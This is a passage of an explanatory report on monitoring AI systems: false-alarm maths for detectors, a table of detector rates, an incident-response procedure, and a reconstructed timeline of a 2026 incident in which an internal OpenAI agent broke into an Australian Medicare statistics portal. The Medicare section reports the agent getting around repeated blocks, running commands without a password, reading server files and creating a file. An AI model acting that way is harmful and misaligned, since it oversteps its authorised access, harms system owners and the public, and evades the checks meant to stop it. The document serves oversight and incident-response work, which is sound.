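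Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, because it would produce 10 real alarms and still about 50 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. *HALLMARK* (2026) gives an example from software that looks for invented citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations are invented, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer invented citations, but the share of its flags that are correct is more than twice as large, because it raises far fewer false alarms.

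The same calculation shows what some of the detectors described above would do if 1% of outputs or runs were bad:

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in *HalluPeer* | 85% | 0.3% | 74% |
| Guard model with measures of unusual input | 44.8% | 1% | 31% |
| Language model judge in *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 15% |
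| Detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | 72% | About 5% | 12% |
| Detector in *The Detectability Gap* | 66–88% | Up to 30% | 2–3% |

These detectors did different tasks, so the table doesn't rank them. It shows why a supplier's detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

A detector can still save work when most of its alarms are false. If each check takes five minutes, checking 58 alarms takes less than five hours, while checking all 1,000 outputs would take 83 hours. But people who see six false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all.

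The number of alarms can also reveal drift. If the share of wrong outputs rose from 1% to 3%, the detector would raise about 73 alarms per 1,000 outputs instead of 58. A unit that produces 1,000 outputs a day could see 73 alarms on one day by chance, but almost certainly not every day for a week. The unit would then have to find out whether the model had got worse or an unfamiliar kind of document was causing more false alarms.

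### Responding to an alarm

Since most alarms are false, the first response should take little effort. The software holds only the flagged output, and a person checks it. A confirmed error or a cluster of alarms calls for a stronger response.

Suppose the fuel model and the spreadsheet disagree on 7 of Thursday's 40 estimates, when they normally disagree on about one. The officer on duty saves the logs and holds every fuel estimate that has not gone out. If the system were an agent, the officer would also cancel its access token so it couldn't do more damage during the investigation.

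The unit then falls back on a method it has already practised. Planners can use the spreadsheet, or return to the previous model if the supplier still offers it. Without a fallback, the officer would be under pressure to release the doubtful estimates.

An investigator next looks for the cause and for the last time the system definitely worked. If the records show that the supplier changed the model on Tuesday, the unit has to recheck three days of work, or 120 estimates. It should start with the estimates for convoys that haven't left and warn anyone who has already received a wrong figure. If nobody can tell when the fault began, the unit has to recheck everything since the last re-test the model passed. With weekly tests, that could be 200 estimates, which is a good reason to test more often.

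Before the unit resumes, someone has to reproduce the fault and show that the repair removes it. The repaired system also has to pass the fixed set of test cases, with this failure added. The system's owner then decides whether to restart it, and after a restart the spreadsheet runs alongside the model for a while. Even 100 consecutive estimates without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, so the closer checks should not end after a few good days.

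### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long a harmful action can go unnoticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the public announcement.

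| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

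OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor.

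The breach came to light only because OpenAI was investigating something else. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company began an extensive review of its models' behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs, so even a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would have raised millions of false alarms.

Live monitoring of the agent's actions might have caught the breach within minutes. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around the blocks. Anthropic's gateway for Claude Code stops an agent after three refusals in a row, and a similar rule could count refusals by outside websites. The portal could also have raised an alarm when a request for statistics created a file on its server. Cyprus Mail reports that the Australian investigation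 will examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach.

OpenAI took at least 29 days after the discovery to tell Services Australia, and then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the email.

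An organisation whose agents use outside systems can shorten these delays by deciding in advance whom it will notify, how, and how soon. It should have a telephone number for urgent cases as well as an email address. It can test both by sending a harmless message and timing the reply.
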